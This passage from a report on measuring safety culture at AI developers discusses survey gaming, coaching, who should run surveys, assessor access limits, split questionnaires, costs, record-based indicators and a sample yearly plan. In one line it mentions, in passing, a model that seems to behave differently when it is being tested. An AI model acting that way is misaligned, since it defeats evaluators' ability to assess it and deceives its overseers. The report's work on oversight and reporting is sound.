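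Managers have a more direct incentive to influence answers if their bonus or promotion depends on the score. In a team of nine, persuading two people to change their answers raises the favourable score from 56% (five of nine) to 78% (seven of nine). A manager could do this without threatening anyone, by mentioning in a meeting that executives read the results and that a low score might cost the team some of its budget. A company that wants honest answers should therefore keep team scores out of bonuses and judge managers on how they respond to problems the survey reveals.

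The company itself has an incentive to report good results to a regulator, since under Measure 8.3 only a good survey result counts as a sign of a healthy risk culture. If it runs a monthly pulse survey, it can pick the best month, whereas an annual survey gives it only one result to report. Suppose the true favourable share is 70% and 100 randomly chosen people answer each month. By chance alone, the best of twelve months will show about 77% on average. The company can prevent this by telling the regulator in advance which month it will report, or by reporting all twelve.

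### Coaching

When everyone knows the three questions in advance, it is easy to coach staff on the answers. A manager can explain the expected answers in a minute, and a company can put the reporting channels on a poster the week before the survey. The poster is not really cheating, because staff are supposed to know the channels and some will remember them afterwards. But telling staff that "we're all comfortable raising concerns here" can raise the score without making anyone more comfortable.

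A long questionnaire is harder to rehearse than a pulse survey, because few people would memorise good answers to 50 items. An employee who has learned only to agree with everything will also give unfavourable answers to the negatively worded items. But staff can still follow a general instruction to be positive. An engineer who wants to make her company look good can work out the favourable answer to almost any item as she reads it, and anyone can download established questionnaires such as the NOSACQ-50 beforehand.

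Changing the questions helps a short survey more than lengthening it would. A developer could keep forty tested items and draw three at random each quarter. Each item would then have a 7.5% chance of appearing, so a manager would have to coach his team on all forty. But the quarterly results would be harder to compare, because some items are much easier to agree with than others. A compromise is to keep two items fixed to show the trend and rotate the rest.

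Rotating some of the questions can also expose coaching. If the share of favourable answers on the two fixed items jumps from 60% to 85% while related rotating items, which nobody could prepare for, stay at 60%, the company should suspect coaching. A real improvement in how managers treat bad news ought to raise both.

### Who should run the survey?

A company that runs its own survey can act on the results quickly and has an accurate staff list, so it can calculate a response rate. However, its employees must trust the people who decide their pay, promotion and dismissal. The company also controls what it publishes. A company-run survey may be good enough for routine pulse questions, such as whether teams have time to look into odd test results, but it is a poor way to ask about retaliation.

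A contractor can keep staff's answers from the company if the contract says so. The contract should state who owns the raw data, when the contractor must delete it, and what happens if the company asks for it during a leak investigation. Even then, the company decides whether to hire the contractor again, and a contractor that wants the work might agree to softer wording or to a report that leads with the best figures.

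An outside body such as AIWI doesn't depend on the company's money and can publish what it finds. But AIWI has no staff list, and its respondents are self-selected. A regulator could solve part of this problem by requiring the company to hand over its staff list.

Using an outside assessor is not enough if the company controls access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

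That rule may work well for technical claims. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off in June, Apollo can look for evidence in the logs. It can't check a claim that employees are afraid in the same way, because the main evidence is what employees say. OpenAI might also be unable to confirm that claim without asking the same frightened employees.

Apollo's contact with staff has limits too. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' copy of an NPR report, says that if employees OpenAI has not approved in advance approach the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. But an employee who wants to report pressure from her manager may not want the company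 notified first. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang had already worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

Results that go to a regulator would be most convincing if an outside body had a full staff list, sole control of the answers, and the right to publish the results whatever they are. The company would have to agree to this before the survey starts. It could still check the draft for trade secrets, but a finding such as 40% of engineers being afraid to raise concerns is not a trade secret.

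## How can short and full surveys be combined with other evidence?

A full questionnaire is better for identifying problems, and a pulse survey is better for tracking whether they change. Most AI developers would need both, along with interviews and records of what people did. Other industries have no standard method. The National Academies report *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* recommends that oil companies regularly assess their safety cultures to complement incident rates, but it found no single agreed best approach.

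### Which survey for which purpose?

| Purpose | Survey that serves it best | Why |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis | Full questionnaire, then interviews | The company doesn't yet know which aspect of safety climate is weak, and a few questions would cover only what their writer already suspected |
| Tracking after a change | Pulse of a few items from the full questionnaire, with at least one round before the change | Several rounds of the same items show whether an effect lasts |
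| Comparing companies | The same full questionnaire or tested short form everywhere, in the same weeks | Different items can give very different scores for the same staff |
| Evidence for a regulator | Full questionnaire, run by an outside body on a date fixed in advance | The company can't pick the easiest questions or the best month |
| Early warning | Pulse about recent events, read together with records | A yearly survey could come months too late |

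Surveys are weakest at early warning, because a dangerous shortcut that only a team of six knows about will barely change the company's score. A company needs a reporting channel to catch such problems, and somebody who acts on the reports.

A questionnaire can also be the wrong place to start. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns in its *Patient safety culture toolkit* that a survey can be ineffective or even harmful in a hospital with very little trust, because staff may expect nothing to improve or fear that someone will trace their answers. Trust could also be very low at an AI developer that has just dismissed safety researchers. The developer might do better to have an outsider interview staff first, although it could also use low trust as an excuse never to run a survey.

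The Commission recommends a full survey every two to three years, which leaves time to act on the results. At an AI developer, half the staff may be new by the next survey, so a yearly survey seems more sensible.

### Three designs between the extremes

The simplest compromise is to run the full questionnaire once a year and repeat a few of its items in pulse surveys, as England's NHS does. Each year, the company can check whether scores on the pulse items still rise and fall with the full score. Between full questionnaires, it learns nothing about the subjects the pulse leaves out. People may also answer an item differently in a short pulse than among the 47 other items in the full questionnaire, so it is safer to compare pulses with each other than with the full questionnaire.

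With rotating blocks, everyone answers part of the questionnaire now and another part later. For example, a company could divide 48 items into a core of three and three blocks of 15, then ask all staff the core and a different block in January, May and September, for 18 items each time. One drawback is that each block's subjects are measured in a different month. If a security breach happens in April, the May block may score badly because of the breach rather than because its subject is a particular weakness. A fall in the core scores between January and May would be a clue that this had happened.

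A split questionnaire covers all the subjects in one survey by giving different people different parts. The company again has 48 items, but divides them into a core of three items and five blocks of nine items each. Each person gets the core and one random block, 12 items in total. If 500 people respond, each core item gets 500 answers and each of the others gets about 100. If 80% of the answers to an item are favourable, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points for a core item and 8 for any other item.

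| | Full questionnaire plus pulse | Rotating blocks | Split questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per person in each round | 48 once a year, 3 in each pulse | 18 | 12 |
| Answers to a non-core item from 500 respondents | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Answers to a non-core item from a team of ten | 10 | 10 | 2 on average |
| Subjects covered in each round | All once a year, very few in a pulse | About a third, plus the core | All |

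Splitting the questionnaire works least well for small teams. In a team of ten, only two people answer each block, which is too few to reveal much about the team, and reporting their answers would expose both of them. If the company reports only on groups of at least eight respondents, a team needs at least 40 respondents to see results for all five blocks. Individuals also have no complete score, since each person answers only 12 of the 48 items. This hardly matters if the company reports only averages, and anyone who identifies a respondent learns 12 answers instead of 48.

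The company also can't tell how answers in different blocks are related, because each person answers only one block. It couldn't check, for instance, whether people who feel rushed before releases are more likely to distrust management. Giving everyone two blocks would fix this. Each person would answer 21 items, and about 50 people would answer any given pair of blocks. *Split questionnaire design literature review*, by Cooney, Creel and colleagues, describes an older method called matrix sampling, which gives each person a random sample of items instead of a fixed block. With nine random items per person, only about 18 of the 500 respondents would answer any given pair of items.

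Researchers often fill in the missing answers statistically, which is called imputation. GESIS, a German social science institute, reports in *Split Questionnaire Designs as a clever way to make surveys shorter* (2025) that in a simulation with German survey data, imputation worked best when items had been assigned to blocks at random. Single-topic blocks did worse because a person's answer to one item helps predict their answers to related items, and these blocks leave all the related items missing together. The advantage of random assignment depends on enough people answering items from more than one block. If each person gets only one block, single-topic blocks seem better for an AI developer, because the same 100 people then answer all nine items on, say, release pressure, and the company can calculate a score and its alpha. The company can report averages without imputation.

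Splitting a questionnaire may not raise the response rate much. *Improving college student survey response rates* reports an experiment with 62,621 students at 20 US institutions who had not responded to a standard survey. Researchers randomly assigned them to the full 109 questions or to one of five short versions with 14 to 20 questions. Among final-year students, the average response rate was 4.6% for the short versions and 3.0% for the long one. Among first-year students, it was 3.8% and 3.3%. The long version still produced more answers in total. If every respondent answered every question, 100 final-year students would give 327 answers to the long version and 92 to a 20-question version. These students had already ignored several emails, so the effect on an AI developer's staff could be different. The better reason to split is that each person spends less time answering.

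### What the surveys cost

If all 1,000 employees at a company answer, a 15-minute yearly questionnaire takes 250 hours of staff time. A one-minute monthly pulse takes 200 hours a year, only 50 fewer, because it runs 12 times. The 12-item split version would take each person just under four minutes, or about 63 hours in total, so the company could run it four times a year in about the same time as one full questionnaire.

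Surveys take staff time beyond answering the questions. The Australian Commission estimates that a hospital survey takes a coordinator three to six weeks and an analyst one to two, plus about ten days from executives and other staff, or roughly 240 to 400 hours in total. The table also includes the assumptions that each pulse takes two days to prepare and analyse, and that every team spends half an hour discussing each set of results.

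| Task | Yearly questionnaire | Monthly pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | 250 hours | 200 hours |
| Organising and analysing | 240 to 400 hours | About 190 hours |
| Discussing the results | 500 hours | 6,000 hours |

No company would spend 6,000 hours discussing a one-minute survey, so most monthly results would go undiscussed. The Commission warns that measuring culture without acting on the results can damage that culture. A quarterly pulse survey that teams discuss only when something has changed seems easier to sustain.

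### A survey followed by interviews

A cybersecurity study shows what a company can miss if it relies only on a questionnaire. Bach, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) studied their own employer, the Norwegian risk management company DNV, in *When Technology Isn't Enough*. They chose two countries based on DNV's phishing simulations, in which the company sends its staff fake scam emails. Country 1 usually did better than other countries, and Country 2 usually did worse. The researchers wanted to know whether cultural differences could explain the gap.

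The survey had 62 items about knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. In Country 1, 67% of 258 people responded, and in Country 2, 30% of 113 did. Average scores were high in both countries, from about 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5. Only one of nine measures differed significantly between the countries, and Country 2 did better on it. The survey therefore did not explain the phishing results, although with only 34 respondents in Country 2, it could easily have missed real differences.

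The researchers then interviewed 20 people in Country 1 and 10 in Country 2 and learned at least three things that the scores had not shown.

One likely reason for the low response rate in Country 2, 30%, was that the survey invitation contained a link, and staff there had a policy against links in emails. Some of them had reported the invitation as phishing. At least some of the people who didn't respond were therefore following the rules, though an outsider who saw only the response rate might have suspected fear or indifference.

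The interviews also showed that a high score can hide problems. Incident reporting was among the highest-scoring subjects in both countries, and nearly everyone interviewed felt comfortable reporting a problem. But most had only reported phishing emails, which takes one click. They were unsure what else to report or how, and it was often unclear what happened to a concern after they told their manager. An AI developer could have the same problem with the EU's first statement, about being comfortable raising concerns. Its engineers might be comfortable reporting a bug but not know what to do about a model that seems to behave differently when it is being tested.

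Interviewees in Country 1 worried about external workers, who often had no company computer and less access to training and policies. These workers made up more than half of the survey's respondents there. AI developers also use contractors, for example to test models, and a survey of employees alone would miss them.

None of the external workers agreed to be interviewed, so the researchers heard about them only from other people. The interviewers also worked for DNV, which may have made it harder for interviewees to admit that they were afraid of reporting. The difference in phishing results remains unexplained. Bach and colleagues suggest that a ban on links can improve phishing results without improving the wider culture, but the country with the ban had done worse.

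Some organisations do more than interview staff. In *A Global Tour d'Horizon of Conduct Risk Methodologies* (2024), Siegenthaler describes how the manager of Norway's oil fund let an anthropologist observe its staff for several months and then published the report. NatWest, a British bank, has an audit team that compares interviews and observation with surveys, targets, policies and staff records. These accounts describe what the organisations do but don't show that the methods prevent trouble.

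Small teams could use a group discussion instead of a survey. *Patient safety culture*, from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, describes one method, the Manchester Patient Safety Framework. A team sorts cards and discusses where it stands on nine or ten aspects of safety, on a scale from "why waste time on patient safety?" to safety as part of everything it does. A team of six at an AI developer could do this without any statistics. However, it would work badly if people are afraid of their manager or one another, because everyone hears what everyone else says.

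### Records and how they mislead

The Australian Commission treats low reporting in a hospital as a possible sign of trouble and a rise in reporting as possible progress. But a rise can also mean that more is going wrong, so it helps to use a survey to find out how many people had something to report.

Suppose 20 people at an AI developer reported a concern about a model in the first half of the year and 40 did in the second. If 100 people had a concern in the first half and 50 in the second, the share who reported it rose from 20% to 80%, so there was less to worry about and people were much more willing to speak up. If the number with a concern instead rose from 100 to 200, the share stayed at 20% and the company had twice as many problems. The company should also count reports by type, since DNV's staff used their reporting button often but almost only for one thing.

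The time a company takes to resolve concerns is useful too, but an average of closed cases leaves out those still open. If managers settle eight concerns in five days each and ignore two for 200 days, the average is five days. It is better to report how many concerns are still open after 30 days, and to ask people who raised concerns whether they got a proper answer.

Departures are even harder to interpret. Safety researchers may leave because they have lost faith in the company, because a competitor offered them more money, or because their shares have made them rich. Low turnover can also be a bad sign, since unhappy staff may be waiting for their shares and critics may already have left. Comparing safety teams with other teams at the same company controls for some of these causes. Chance still matters in small teams, since one extra resignation in a team of 20 raises the turnover rate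 by five percentage points.

Researchers have also tried to measure culture from existing text and records. In *Unobtrusive Indicators of Culture for Organizations*, Reader, Gillespie and colleagues (2020) reviewed 35 articles with 135 such indicators, taken from sources such as annual reports, emails, staff reviews on websites and executive pay. For 12 of the 135 indicators (9%), they found evidence both that the indicator measures what it should and that it is linked to outcomes. For another 52, they found one of these two kinds of evidence. Of the rest, 54 did not clearly measure shared values; lawsuits, for example, may reflect the people who sue more than the company.

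Text did better than records of company practices, but it is easy to misread. Reader and colleagues point out that managers may write about a value because they want the company to have it, not because it already does. Employees who mention ethics in an online review may be praising the company or accusing it of fraud. A count of the word "safety" in an AI developer's blog posts would have the same weakness. Most of the indicators were about general subjects such as integrity and results, and few of the outcomes concerned safety.

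An AI developer has far more text than this, including internal messages. Siegenthaler mentions that the banks ING and Citi are working on ways to analyse emails and chats with AI. Software could count how often engineers say in chat that they have no time to look into a test result. But if engineers learn that the company scans their messages for signs of discontent, they will have those conversations elsewhere and may trust the next survey less. Minutes of release meetings and automatic test logs are safer sources because they record decisions rather than private opinions. They are also relevant to some of the EU Code's other indicators, such as whether reports lead to action.

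When a survey and the records disagree, the company should look for the reason instead of averaging them. If 85% of staff say that managers listen but nobody has looked into a third of the alarming test results, either the staff don't know about those results or they don't think managers are to blame. Interviews could help the company find out which.

### A specimen plan for one year

The plan below is inferred from evidence mostly from hospitals, nuclear plants and other workplaces. No AI developer is known to have tried it. It assumes 1,000 staff, including contractors who work on models, of whom 600 answer each survey.

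| When | What happens | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| January | An outside body with a full staff list sends everyone a 48-item questionnaire. Managers announce it in meetings beforehand, so that nobody mistakes it for phishing | Up to 250 hours |
| February | The outside body interviews 30 people for 45 minutes each: 20 chosen at random and 10 from groups with low or puzzling results | About 23 hours |
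| March | The company publishes the results and what it will change | Depends on the changes |
| April, July and October | The outside body sends everyone a two-minute pulse of five items from the questionnaire, three fixed and two that rotate | Up to 100 hours in total |
| End of each quarter | The outside body compares the answers with records of concerns, test results and departures | None for most staff |

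Each person spends at most 21 minutes a year on the surveys. The three fixed items could be:

1. Managers here listen when someone raises a concern about a model.
2. We have enough time to look into worrying test results before a release.
3. In the past three months, have you held back a concern about serious harm from one of our models? (Yes / No, I raised it / I had no such concern)

The company and the outside body agree in advance on what triggers an inquiry. Any one of these is enough:

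- The favourable score on either of the first two items falls by at least 6 percentage points across the company, or by at least 14 in a department with about 100 respondents. Chance alone would seldom cause a fall that large.
- More than a quarter of those who had a concern held it back, even if the figure hasn't changed since the last round.
- The response rate in a department falls by 15 points or more.
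- The survey looks good, but more than one in ten alarming test results has had no investigation after 30 days.
- Someone makes a credible report of retaliation or of a skipped safety test. This needs no survey result at all.

The outside body runs the inquiry and reports to the board within 60 days. It first checks whether a different mix of people answered, because that takes a day and may explain the change. It must not try to find out who gave the bad answers. A sudden rise can also be worth checking if the fixed items improve and the rotating ones don't.

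The company publishes the results of every round, including the bad ones, on a date it has announced in advance. For each item it gives the exact wording, the number of people invited, the number who answered, and the share who chose each answer. It also lists the inquiries it opened and what it did about them. It doesn't publish written comments or results for small groups. The outside body also sends the results by department directly to the regulator. If the company cancels a round, it has to announce that and give the reason.

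The thresholds of a quarter, 15 points and one in ten are judgements, and a company should adjust them once it has a year or two of its own data. It should make any changes before a survey, never after seeing the results. The limits of 6 and 14 points depend on the number of respondents, so a smaller company would need larger limits.

A developer with 60 employees shouldn't copy this plan. If 36 of them responded, the score on an item could change by 20 points by chance, and most teams would be too small for a report of their own. An outsider could instead interview every employee for 45 minutes, which would take 45 hours of staff time.
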